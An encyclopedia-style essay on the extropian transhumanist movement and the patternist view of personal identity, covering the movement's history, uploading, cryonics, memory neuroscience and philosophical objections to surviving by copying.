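# Patternism and extropian thought, and their part in the debate over AI risk

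## Extropians, transhumanists and the ideas they started from

Extropianism was a transhumanist movement, active mainly from 1988 to 2006, whose members expected technology to remove the limits on human life and intelligence. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the present limits of body and mind. Many extropians also held that a person is a pattern of information or processing, so whatever continues the pattern continues the person, even on hardware other than a brain. This view is now usually called patternism.

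Several founders of AI safety (the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm) first argued about superhuman minds on the movement's mailing list. Some members expected people to become such minds themselves through gradual, voluntary self-improvement. Others were content for machines to replace humanity as its descendants. A few came to believe that a superhuman mind would probably cause disaster unless its makers got its goals right beforehand.

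### The journal, the institute and the list

Max More, born Max O'Connor in Bristol in 1964, studied at Oxford and moved to Los Angeles in the late 1980s for a doctorate in philosophy. There, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a history from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he and another graduate student founded a journal called *Extropy*. The other student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, had coined "extropy" in January 1988 as an opposite to "entropy", the measure of disorder in physics. The first issue came out the same year.

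The journal began with the subtitle "Vaccine for Future Shock" and later became "The Journal of Transhumanist Thought". Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page on the magazine, counts 17 issues up to 1996. One 47-page issue from 1993, which Neural's *Extropy n.2* catalogues, shows the kind of topics the journal covered. It included the roboticist Hans Moravec on "Pigs in cyberspace", the programmer Hal Finney on protecting privacy with electronic cash, Max More on technological self-transformation, and J. Storrs Hall on nanocomputers.

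The Extropy Institute grew out of the journal. Vita-More (2006), in *Extropy Institute's Future*, wrote that More and Bell founded it in 1990, but More's 1998 information sheet, *Extropy Institute*, gave the date as 1992. Possibly one date is for the start and the other for the legal incorporation. The institute had little money. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalled two graduate students "with no money". The mailing list opened in 1991, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. Conferences followed, the first in 1994 and the fifth in San Jose in June 2001. The Observer (1995) described extropian T-shirts, a special handshake, the greeting "Upward and Outward!" and the habit of taking an upbeat new name, as More had.

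On 3 May 2006 Natasha Vita-More, then the institute's president, told the list that the board had voted unanimously to close. She wrote that the institute deemed its mission "essentially completed". That mission, as she described it, was to work out a philosophy, encourage debate and build a culture of activists. The board wanted to turn next to the proactionary principle, More's rule that anyone proposing to restrict a technology must weigh the benefits that would be lost, with a presumption in favour of freedom to innovate. Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* placed the institute's real end a few years earlier, when it had become clear that it would not attempt the kind of expansion that the Foresight Nanotech Institute had managed.

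The list outlived the institute and is the main source for what extropians argued, but its public record has gaps. In July 1996, More told subscribers in *The Extropian Principles* (1996) that the list had moved to a new server and that posts were now appearing on the archive. The public record seems to start about then, so the first five years are largely unavailable. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* provides a searchable copy of the old archive, with about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Adrian Tymes, who posted on the old list and on its successor, extropy-chat, pointed out to the copy's maker that the successor's archive begins about a year and a half after the old one ends. Adding the newer messages brings the collection to about 256,000 over twenty years.

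The journal is better preserved. Deku-shrub (2017), in *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, reported collecting most of the issues, and a commenter later claimed to have scans of the rest except number 2. That issue, which contains More's review of Moravec's book *Mind Children*, probably survives somewhere, since Reboil lists its contents. For the years 1991 to 1996, a historian has the journal, some press coverage and people's memories. It is therefore hard to check a claim that a member was the first on the list to make an argument that could have come up before the summer of 1996. Even after that date, 2,000 people were writing as individuals, so a striking post is evidence of what its author thought that day, not of a shared doctrine.

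### Who belonged, and how closely

More was the movement's philosopher. His 1995 dissertation, *The Diachronic Self*, was about what persists in a person through great change. Natasha Vita-More, an artist, wrote a *Transhumanist Arts Statement* in 1982 and married More in 1996. Robin Hanson is an economist who proposed betting markets in ideas and worked out how copied minds might affect an economy. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, was active in a Swedish transhumanist association, which he told the list had also begun as a mailing list (Sandberg 1999). Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who went to Oxford, wrote the movement's best-known scholarly history, *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), and later the book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, began as an enthusiast for superhuman machines and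 became the leading advocate of the safety view. Finney was a programmer, a cryptographer and an early user of Bitcoin.

Moravec wrote two articles for the journal, and More put Moravec's *Mind Children* on the movement's reading list, warning that inclusion did not imply full agreement in either direction. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, are often listed as "notable members". Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, from about 2003, lists them only as members of its Council of Advisors. More's *The Proactionary Principle* names Kurzweil as a keynote participant in a 2004 online summit and Minsky as a supporter of it. These are real ties, but an adviser to an organisation has not necessarily argued on its mailing list or accepted its philosophy.

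### The principles, and how they changed

The extropians' closest thing to a creed was a short document that More kept revising. The first version dates from 1990, according to Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. Version 2.01 of August 1992, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, included Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Version 2.6, of January 1996, had five principles. *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More 1998), a draft that More circulated in September 1998, had seven, which remained through version 3.11 of 2003.

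| Version 2.6 (1996) | Version 3.11 (2003) | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | More intelligence, longer life, no fixed limits on development |
| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation | Continual improvement of one's own mind, body and character |
| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism | Positive expectations as a spur to action, as against faith or gloom |
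| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology | Science and technology as the means of exceeding natural limits |
| Spontaneous Order | Open Society | Decentralised, voluntary social arrangements |
| (within other principles) | Self-Direction | Individual freedom and responsibility |
| (within other principles) | Rational Thinking | Reason and criticism over dogma |

The wording of the principles became more restrained over the decade. In 1992 the goals in the first principle included "personal power" and "infinite existence". By 1996 "effectiveness" had replaced "personal power", and More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, called for an "open-ended lifespan" and growth "in healthy directions". One member had already complained in *v2.5 vs v3.0* that duller phrases had replaced the ones he or she had been "chanting over the years".

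More also changed his definition of extropy. In 1996 he defined it as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and several other desirable qualities. In 2003 he defined it as the extent of a living or organisational system's intelligence, functional order, vitality, and capacity and drive for improvement. He added that the word was only a metaphor, not a real entity or force, and admitted in the FAQ that older definitions might have misled people about this. He also explained there that the institute had dropped "Extropianism" in favour of "the philosophy of extropy" because an "ism" too easily hardens into a closed system.

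The 2003 text also dropped some of the most distinctive content, including the 1996 text's references to uploading, biostasis (preservation of the body for later revival) and the Singularity. In its list of coming technologies, "intelligent agents" replaced "artificial intelligence". More wrote in the prologue that the principles "do not specify particular beliefs, technologies, or policies", which offers a reason for these changes. He kept the underlying hope, and both versions look forward to people merging with their technology in a "posthuman synthesis". Both also recommend careful and cautious development of powerful technologies while condemning timidity.

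The largest change was political. A spontaneous order arises without a designer, from many agents each acting on their own information. In 1996 More's main example was the free market, though he also found examples in evolution, ecosystems and the brain. Economists associate Friedrich Hayek with the argument that prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather, so experts who try to direct a whole economy will do worse than the market they replace. More applied the same distrust of central direction to technology. Extropians would resist any state that imposed its own judgement of safety on people experimenting on themselves.

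That reasoning is most persuasive when experimenters bear the risk themselves, as when they try an untested drug or implant, and More did insist that experimenters take responsibility for the outcome. It is much less clear how the reasoning applies to a technology that could injure people who never agreed to the experiment. The 1996 principles contain little guidance on such a technology beyond the line about careful and cautious development.

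In the same text, More had listed democracy alongside tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism as something society was leaving behind on the way to a "polycentric" system of power shared among autonomous agents. By October 1998 he had replaced the principle of Spontaneous Order with Open Society, and in 2003 he favoured the rule of law and said he was not attached to any particular economic structure. The Extropy Institute by then described democracy as one important way to put the principle into practice. It still ruled out Stalinist, socialist, fascist and theocratic extropians, but it had room for both supporters of state-funded science and people who wanted to turn law-making into a market. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* fairly described the result in practice as no official politics and many supporters with libertarian leanings.

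### Transhumanism, superintelligence and the three singularities

In 1990 More defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that seek to guide people towards a posthuman condition. A posthuman, in this usage, is someone who has overcome the biological, neurological and psychological constraints that evolution built into human beings. The biologist Julian Huxley had used the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, but in his version man would remain man. Hanson defined transhumanism as the idea that new technologies are likely to change the world so much in a century or two that our descendants will in many ways no longer be "human". This is a forecast, which a person could accept and still dread. Much confusion about who counts as a transhumanist comes from confusing Hanson's forecast with More's goal.

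The institute treated extropianism as the kind of transhumanism that its principles defined. Members distinguished the two in other ways. Yudkowsky (1998) told a newcomer that extropians put technological advance at the centre, while transhumanists want to surpass their own limits. By this definition, someone who wanted nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to explore the galaxy, but had no desire to live longer or think better, would be an extropian but not a transhumanist. He called himself a "Singularitarian". He wanted something smarter, more powerful and more ethical than himself to exist, and did not care how it came about or what happened to the human race afterwards.

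He meant a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. "Singularity" is harder to define because people use it for at least three different ideas.

In the accelerating-change sense, familiar from Kurzweil's books, technical progress speeds up along a fairly regular curve until it becomes extraordinarily fast. In the event-horizon sense, people today cannot foresee life past a certain point, just as an observer outside a black hole cannot see past its boundary. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, is the usual source for this sense. He thought the future would be unforeseeable because technology would soon create entities more intelligent than humans. The third sense is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one, which would design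 a better one still, and machine intelligence would rise rapidly.

A person can accept any one of these senses without the others. Steady acceleration does not require machines that redesign themselves, and an intelligence explosion could follow decades of slow progress. Acceleration and the event horizon even conflict, since extending a curve to a date decades away is the kind of long-range prediction that the event horizon is supposed to rule out, unless the curve predicts only speed and not what life will be like. Extropian writing tends to mix the senses. In the 1996 principles, More described development accelerating towards a horizon beyond which nobody can accurately foresee life, and he attributed the expectation only to "some of us". He did not mention self-improving machines in that passage, although the intelligence explosion is the sense that matters most in arguments about AI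 risk.

### Cryonics and uploading

Cryonics is the practice of cooling people to very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that later medicine can repair and revive them. Max More was involved in cryonics before the extropian movement began. He joined the American cryonics company Alcor in 1986, helped set up the first European cryonics organisation, and ran Alcor from 2010 to 2020. Many other extropians arranged for their own preservation.

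Dave Krieger made the case for cryonics in the institute's FAQ. He wrote that under a microscope, freezing damage is mostly large cracks between cells, whose edges fit back together like a jigsaw puzzle. Machines able to work molecule by molecule might therefore repair it, along with whatever killed the patient. Krieger conceded that this was far from certain, but the chance of revival after burial or cremation is zero. He borrowed a small table from the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, which shows that people who sign up live if cryonics works and are dead if it fails, while people who don't sign up are dead either way. The table omits the price and the odds, so it shows only that signing up cannot lower anyone's chance of survival. Krieger left readers to judge whether a small chance of revival justifies the fee.

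More saw biostasis as an interim measure against death and uploading as one of the long-term possibilities. Uploading means transferring or copying a particular person's mind from a brain to a computer. Its advocates usually propose doing this through whole brain emulation, in which software reproduces a brain's function by modelling its parts in detail. Biostasis and uploading rest on slightly different assumptions. A revived cryonics patient would wake with their original brain, so enough of its structure must survive the freezing for someone to repair it. An uploaded person might have no brain left, and would still be the same person only if preserving the pattern is enough to preserve the person.

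## The case for treating a person as a pattern

Someone who says an upload would be the same person is claiming numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing, not just exactly alike. Two new coins from the same mint may be exactly alike, but they are still two coins. Patternists think a person is more like the coin's design than its metal, so the same person could exist in a different material, just as the same design can be stamped on different metal.

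The best-known early case for this view is in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which More put on the extropian reading list. Moravec had already worked out much of the argument in an essay. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) contrasted two positions. According to "body identity", a person is the stuff of a human body, and only continuity of that stuff can preserve them. According to "pattern identity", which Moravec favoured, the essence of a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body". "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is mere jelly." On this view, the body is the machinery that supports the process.

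He tested the two positions with an imaginary matter transmitter. It scans a traveller, takes the body apart atom by atom, and sends the description to a receiver, which builds the same arrangement out of local atoms. If body identity is right, the transmitter kills the traveller, and the person who steps out of the receiver is an impostor. If pattern identity is right, the traveller survives in a new body made of different atoms.

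Moravec compared a person to the message "I am not jelly", which passes from his brain through a keyboard and wires into thousands of printed books. He thought every copy was the same message, and that it would survive until the last copy and the last memory of it had gone. He admitted that a person, unlike a sentence, keeps changing, so two running copies of a person would soon become two people.

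### Replacing a brain layer by layer

The transmitter destroys the traveller's body before anyone builds the new one, and many people will object to that. Moravec's best argument has no such gap between the old body and the new. The fullest description of it outside the book is in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book.

1. The patient lies awake, with the skull anaesthetised, beside a computer that has no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain.
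2. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the pulses passing among the neurons. With this map and a thorough knowledge of how human brains are built, the surgeon writes a program that models the layer.
3. The program runs on the computer and receives copies of the real layer's inputs. Patient and surgeon compare its outputs with those of the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until they match almost perfectly.
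4. The patient presses a button. For as long as it is down, electrodes override the layer and feed the program's outputs to the rest of the brain. The patient should feel no difference.
5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old tissue still receives signals, but its output no longer has any effect, and the surgeon removes it.
6. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty the surgeon lifts the hand away and the body dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient wakes in an artificial body.

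In the 1986 version, the surgeon replaces neurons in clumps of about 100. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so the operation would take nearly a billion replacements.

The argument is that replacing one tiny piece of a brain with a perfect substitute does not end a person, and no later replacement differs in any important way from the first, so the person should survive the last one too. Anyone who disagrees has to either name the piece whose removal was fatal or hold that the person faded away gradually while talking normally throughout, and both positions are uncomfortable.

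However, the button is weaker evidence than it seems. By step 3 the surgeon has made sure that the rest of the brain will get the same signals either way, so the patient would report no difference even if something had been lost. Arguments from small steps also have a familiar weakness. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, but removing enough grains does not.

Moravec took the idea much further. He thought that someone could take a program that simulates a person and rewrite it until it was unrecognizable, even dropping some of its operations, and the person would remain intact because the two programs are mathematically equivalent. He pointed out that software tools speed up programs with tricks similar to one the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss used as a boy. When told to add the numbers from 1 to 100, Gauss noticed that they form 50 pairs that each add up to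 101, so he could multiply to get 5,050 instead of adding the numbers one by one.

This fits badly with Moravec's own definition, which says that preserving the process preserves the person, because Gauss got the right answer by skipping most of the process. If only the results matter, it is hard to explain why anyone needs to run the program at all. Moravec saw this problem and wondered whether a person could exist merely as a description in a book, or as pure mathematics, but he declined to pursue the idea.

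### Three claims inside one argument

The patient survives Moravec's operation only if three separate things are true. A mind must be a computation, meaning that what matters in a brain is how it processes information. That computation must be able to run on other hardware. And running it there must preserve the original person rather than create a new one.

Writers often treat these ideas together. In *Future Minds*, a philosopher's critique of transhumanism, Schneider (2008) observed that transhumanists generally regard the mind as a program and the brain as its hardware. Since a program can in principle run on silicon as well as on carbon, they conclude that a person need not stay in a brain. Philosophers call the idea that different materials can support the same mental state "multiple realisability", and Schneider described it as commonly held but controversial.

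A person can accept some of patternism's claims and reject others. Someone might believe that a computer could think and feel exactly as a human does, yet regard an upload as a new person with copied memories. Someone else might expect to survive the matter transmitter but deny that minds are computations, because the transmitter would produce another living brain, not a computer.

The evidence that could settle them also differs. If engineers replaced part of an animal's brain with electronics and the animal still knew its way through a maze, that would be evidence that minds can run on other hardware. No such experiment could show that the original person had survived, because a survivor and a perfect replica would behave in the same way. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* overlooks this when it cites cochlear and retinal implants as support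 for the pattern view, arguing that a small part of the wearer's self now operates as technology. The implants do show that a nervous system can use signals from a machine, but they stand in for damaged sense organs, and hardly anyone thought that a person's identity depended on those.

### The argument from turnover, and the word "patternism"

Kurzweil's argument for the pattern view starts from biology. In a passage from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that Schneider quotes, he wrote that the body replaces most of its cells within weeks, and that neurons, which last much longer, change all their molecules within a month. He compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water changes every instant. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had made the same point about the body's changing substance.

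The claim of a month is probably too strong, since most neurons keep their DNA for life. But the argument doesn't need complete replacement. What matters most here is that memories outlast the molecules involved in storing them, and there is some evidence for that. PsyPost's *Scientists discover glue that holds memory together in fascinating neuroscience breakthrough* describes a study of two proteins. One of them, KIBRA, binds to the synapses (the junctions between neurons) that were active during learning. It helps the other, an enzyme called PKMζ, stay attached to those synapses and keep them strong while the cell replaces other components that break down.

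Turnover therefore makes it very hard to maintain that a person is a particular collection of atoms, but it does not show that a person is a pattern. A person could instead be a living brain or body, which lasts by replacing its parts a few at a time, as a club lasts while its members come and go. Kurzweil's stream is a good example. If an engineer reproduced its ripples in another river, most people would say there were now two streams with the same ripples. Patterns also change, since people learn and forget every day, so a patternist still has to explain how much of the pattern must last.

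The view that a person is a pattern is older than the name "Patternism". Moravec wrote of "pattern identity", and Kurzweil called his position "Patternism" in 2005. Schneider used the label for what she took to be the typical transhumanist view. She considered it an updated form of the psychological continuity theory, which goes back to John Locke in the 1690s and identifies a person with their memories, capacity for self-reflection and overall psychological make-up.

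The AI researcher Ben Goertzel uses the same word for something else. His book *The Hidden Pattern* (2006) presents a "patternist philosophy of mind", a theory of what minds are made of. For Goertzel, a pattern in some thing X is anything that produces X and is simpler than X. A mind is then the set of patterns in an intelligent system, together with those that arise between the system and its surroundings. He also measures how intense a pattern is. If c(X) is the complexity of X and c(P) is the complexity of the pattern P, then in the simplest version

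intensity = (c(X) − c(P)) / c(X).

Suppose X is the string "01" written out 500 times, which takes 1,000 characters. The instruction "print '01' 500 times" produces X and takes only 20. If we measure complexity by the number of characters, the intensity is (1,000 − 20) / 1,000, or 0.98. For 1,000 characters chosen by tossing a coin, usually no instruction is much shorter than one that contains the whole string, so the intensity is about zero and there is effectively no pattern. The figures depend on the language the instructions are written in, and fuller versions of the definition also count the effort of carrying out the instructions.

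A person could accept all of this theory and still think that uploading would kill them. The theory also conflicts slightly with Moravec's use of the word "pattern". A description of a brain that listed every molecule might be no simpler than the brain itself. It would then not be a pattern in Goertzel's sense, even though it would be a perfect blueprint for a matter transmitter.

### More's theory of survival

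More's 1995 dissertation is the most careful extropian treatment of survival. Members of the mailing list already discussed the subject often. In one of his posts there, *Identity, copies, and survival*, More asked whether anyone knew how many times they had discussed it since 1991.

More built on the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argued that a person's existence over time consists of physical and psychological facts, with no further self behind them. Psychological connectedness, in Parfit's terms, consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a disposition. Parfit counted it as strong when the number of links over any day is at least half the number in the life of nearly any actual person. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember nothing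 of being ten, but she is continuous with the child she was if strong links connect each day of her life to the next.

This leaves open what has to cause the continuity. More (2014) compared four answers by applying them to five imaginary cases in *The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1*, which he posted on his blog long after writing it.

| Case | The brain itself must continue | Any reliable process will do | Any process that depends on the original person will do (More's view) | No causal link is needed |
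|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons move a patient's brain into a cloned body | Same person | Same person | Same person | Same person |
| A booth in Los Angeles scans and atomises a traveller, and a booth in Tokyo builds the body from new atoms | Someone else | Same person | Same person | Same person |
| Scientists in 2330 reconstruct Francis Bacon from the traces he left in the world | Someone else | Someone else | Same person | Same person |
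| Beings in the distant future create every possible person, one of whom is exactly like Bacon | Someone else | Someone else | Someone else | Same person |
| An exact double of Bacon appears through a random quantum event | Someone else | Someone else | Someone else | Same person, in the most radical version |

Max More thought it narrow-minded to insist on the normal cause, because what is normal changes. Many people now get good eyesight from glasses, though it once required good eyes. If artificial brain parts became common, it would be odd to say that they preserved people only once enough people had them.

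Reliability is harder to dismiss. More imagined an epidemic that destroys most people's brains. A brain would then be an unreliable support for a mind, but few would doubt that those who escaped the disease were still themselves. The reconstruction of Bacon could be just as reliable as a brain in that world, yet far more people would doubt that the result was Bacon. More concluded that doubts grow when the cause lies outside the body, regardless of how reliable it is.

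But More did not drop the causal link altogether. He required it to be necessary to explain why the later person exists and sufficient to explain the likeness. If Bacon's double in the fourth case came across some of the real Bacon's writings and carried out a plan in them, that would causally connect the two. More did not count such a connection, because it would not explain why the double exists or resembles Bacon.

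By this test, an exact match of pattern is not enough for survival, so More was a patternist only with a qualification. The qualification blocks the reasoning that led Moravec towards people who exist as pure mathematics, since a description not derived from a person is not that person. Its drawback is that two beings alike in every detail could be different people solely because their histories differ. A critic who thinks the history of the brain's matter is important too can fairly ask why only More's kind of history counts.

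More also disagreed with Parfit about how much people should care about their distant future. Someone with 100 psychological characteristics might keep 50 of them. The later person could have only those 50, those plus 50 new ones, or 5,000 in total, including the 50. Connectedness, measured from the earlier person, is 50% in all three cases. More expected nearly everyone to prefer the second future to the first, and most people to prefer the third to the second. He concluded that concern for one's future should not simply be proportional to connectedness, and in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014) he repeated that it can rationally exceed the degree of connectedness.

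This result was welcome to people who hoped to keep changing themselves for centuries. The preference is weaker evidence than he claimed, since parents also want their children to grow far beyond them and do not conclude that they and their children are the same people.

In *Abstract*, the dissertation's summary, More (2014) added that philosophers had often overrated memory. Intentions, dispositions, values and projects also hold a person together, and uploading that kept a person's memories but lost their values would be a poor sort of survival.

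### Death as the loss of information

The pattern view changes what it means to die. Max More replaced definitions of death that depend on the heart or on consciousness with one based on information. In *The Terminus of the Self*, a dissertation chapter printed in *Cryonics* magazine, More (1994) used this definition to defend the cryonicists' habit of calling the people in storage "patients".

Ralph Merkle, who also wrote about uploading for *Extropy*, is the usual source for the exact criterion. He considers a person dead in the information-theoretic sense when the brain structures that encode memory and personality are so damaged that nobody could recover them, even in principle. For example, nobody can read a shredded letter as it is, but a patient person could recover the words by fitting the strips together. If someone burns the letter and stirs the ashes, the words are gone for practical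 purposes.

The criterion is attractive because it does not change as medicine improves. Doctors once gave up on patients whose hearts had stopped, and now they revive some such patients. Presumably the earlier patients could have been saved in principle, but their doctors lacked the skill. Under this criterion, whether a frozen patient is dead is a factual question about the state of the brain, which nobody can yet answer.

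Merkle's criterion depends on what "in principle" means. In More's story about Bacon, physicists have overthrown quantum uncertainty and can calculate every past state of the universe. In that world, information about a brain would never disappear, so nobody, not even someone who was cremated, would ever have died in Merkle's sense. The criterion is useful only if "in principle" means something like "by any technology the laws of physics allow", and even that definition is open to argument.

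It is also a criterion of death, and someone who believes that a person is a particular brain could accept it too, so it does not by itself support uploading.

### Does the brain store a person in its structure?

Cryonics and uploading from a preserved brain can work only if the brain stores memory and character in lasting physical structure. If memory and character depended on continuous electrical activity, they would be lost when it stopped, and even a perfect map of the preserved brain would not contain them.

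There is good evidence that long-term memory, at least, does not work like that. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) explains that surgeons sometimes cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation, which causes a long period of inactivity across the brain. The patients can still recall long-term memories afterwards. Drugs that block protein production disrupt memory if an animal receives them around the time of training, but do not affect recall if given six or more days later. Since 2012, experimenters have also made animals recall a particular memory by using light to activate neurons they had tagged earlier, and others have erased memories or created artificial ones.

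It is less clear which structures do the storing. The leading candidates are the pattern of connections between neurons and the strength of the synapses. The essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy* imagines people a century from now who can't believe their grandparents refused brain preservation even though science had "stated unequivocally" that the patterning of neural circuits was the seat of the self. Neuroscientists are more divided. *What is memory?*, a 2016 forum by Mu-ming Poo and others, claimed a clear consensus that specific assemblies of synapses store memories. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) found that the great majority of studies supported a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence was still missing. One awkward finding is that the tiny spines that carry many synapses disappear in the cold from mature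 neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and grow back in the same places on rewarming, so something other than the spines must preserve their locations.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores memories between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had abstracts at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About 70% agreed that lasting memories consist mainly of changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. Only 46% agreed that someone with sufficiently advanced science could read even one specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain and its molecules, and 32% disagreed.

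The question closest to the patternist's premise was about a brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, a method that fixes the tissue chemically before cooling it. The researchers asked respondents how likely the brain was to retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, assuming the procedure had gone perfectly. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, and few people chose a figure near the median. The memory specialists gave a lower median than the conference group, 30% against 50%, but there were so few specialists that the difference could easily be chance.

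Respondents gave a median probability of 40% to the more demanding claim that an emulation made from a preserved brain could reproduce the original's long-term memory behaviour. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the living brain's electrical activity. This increase counts against the hope that structure alone will be enough, and nobody made such recordings of the patients now in cryonic storage.

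The response rates were low, at 12% for the memory specialists and 7% for the conference group. One of the three authors also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the answer. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for brain preservation had no special reason to reply. The results probably give a fair idea of how divided neuroscientists are, though they can't establish where the brain stores memories.

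There is less evidence about character. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked whether neuroscientists agree on how the brain stores long-term memories, a question that didn't cover values or temperament. But More thought philosophers had neglected values, dispositions and projects, and a preserved brain might have lost much of these even if someone could still recover a password or the route through a maze from it.

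## Would a copy of the pattern be the same person?

If one computer can carry on a person's pattern, two can do so at the same time. This possibility is the basis for the most damaging objection to the pattern view, which can be stated as a short proof.

Suppose a machine destroys a person's brain while scanning it, and two computers each run a copy of the result. Both uploads remember the person's childhood, and both owe their memories to that person in the same way, so Max More's causal test, which excludes accidental doubles, gives no reason to choose one over the other.

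1. Whoever carries on O's pattern is O.
2. A and B both carry on O's pattern, so A is O and B is O.
3. Numerical identity is transitive: if A is O and O is B, then A is B.
4. But A and B are two people. A can sleep while B is awake, and switching A off would do B no harm.

Line 4 contradicts line 3. A patternist could admit that line 1 fails with two copies and still hope that it holds with only one. But A's computer does the same thing whether or not anyone turns on B's. If A is someone new when B exists, it is hard to see why A would be O when B doesn't. Olson's *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* concludes that no amount of uploading could turn a human being into a person in a computer. That conclusion also requires the assumption that whether A is O depends only on A, O and what connects them.

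Transitivity had already been a problem for simpler theories. Schneider retold Thomas Reid's 1785 story of a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures a flag as a young officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but not the flogging. If remembering someone's experiences makes you that person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. Overlapping chains of memory, like Parfit's, solve Reid's problem but not the problem of A and B, who both have unbroken chains leading back to O.

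### Ways out of the contradiction

The usual repair is to add a condition to line 1, so that whoever carries on O's pattern is O provided that nobody else does. Olson pointed out that a brain scan could then kill someone without harming the brain. If the patient gets up from the scanner while an upload wakes in a computer, two people carry on the pattern, so neither is the patient, who has ceased to exist. Martians could be secretly scanning and copying a woman now. She would cease to exist halfway through a sentence, and a new person with false memories would finish it.

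A "closest continuer" theory avoids this result. It says that O is whichever later person continues O most closely, so the patient with the original brain is O and the upload is not. If there were instead two equally good uploads, neither would be the closest, and O would die. Olson thought it arbitrary to favor the original brain, because if people can survive without any of their old matter, it is odd for that matter to decide between two candidates. Patternists can reply that many facts depend on who else is around, as a runner's gold medal depends on whether a faster runner turned up. But people invented the rules for medals, and whether someone will be alive tomorrow doesn't seem to depend on invented rules.

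Parfit accepted a no-branching condition. He argued that if waking up as A, with no B, would be as good as ordinary survival, adding B surely can't make it as bad as death. "How can a double success be a failure?" he asked. Yet under the condition, O survives only if there is no B. Rather than dispute the proof, Parfit gave up the belief that losing one's identity must be as bad as dying. He inferred that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called relation R, rather than identity. O has that relation to both A and B.

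Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, thought the argument relied on an ambiguity between types and tokens. If a printed page contains the word "the" twenty times, those are twenty tokens of a single type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but anyone can still read the play, because the play is a type. The contradiction disappears on either reading of "is O": if it means being the same type of person, A and B are both O and line 4 is false, and if it means being the same token, line 1 is false.

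Walker admitted that the original token dies in a destructive upload, but he thought uploading could still be worth it. In one of his stories, aliens foresee that a person will have a stroke within twelve hours and lose much of their memory and intelligence. The aliens can make a perfect replica with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. Most people Walker asked preferred to save the replica. But when he asked students and friends about an ordinary teleporter, which would only save them a few weeks of travel, most refused to step in.

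The comparison with *Hamlet* has the same weakness as Moravec's comparison with a printed message, because people, unlike texts, keep changing. The type has to be loose enough to cover a whole life, and the analogy doesn't show how loose that is. Besides, a person who is afraid to die is a token, and Walker agreed that the token won't survive.

Michael Cerullo has defended "branching identity", the idea that O becomes both A and B. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, objected that one thing can't differ from itself. If A and B were both O, and A slept while B was awake, then O would be asleep and awake at the same moment. Anyone who sides with Cerullo must either drop that law of identity or treat a person as something that can be in two places at once, as a colour can.

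David Lewis kept the logic of identity intact by treating a person as a series of stages spread out in time. On his account, two people went into the scanner, having shared every stage of their lives so far, like two railway lines that run along the same track before they part. Olson considered this probably the best defence of uploading. However, it gives up the assumption that there was only one O, and it oddly implies that the number of people in a room today can depend on how many copies somebody makes next year.

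### Schneider's amendment

Schneider rejected line 1. In her 2008 paper she imagined an astronaut whose scan is sent to another planet, where a machine builds a duplicate. If the scanner had left the astronaut unharmed on Earth, the duplicate would plainly be someone else. Who a person is can't depend on whether another creature lives or dies, so the duplicate is still someone else when the scanner destroys the astronaut. She concluded that patternism can't support the hope of surviving by uploading.

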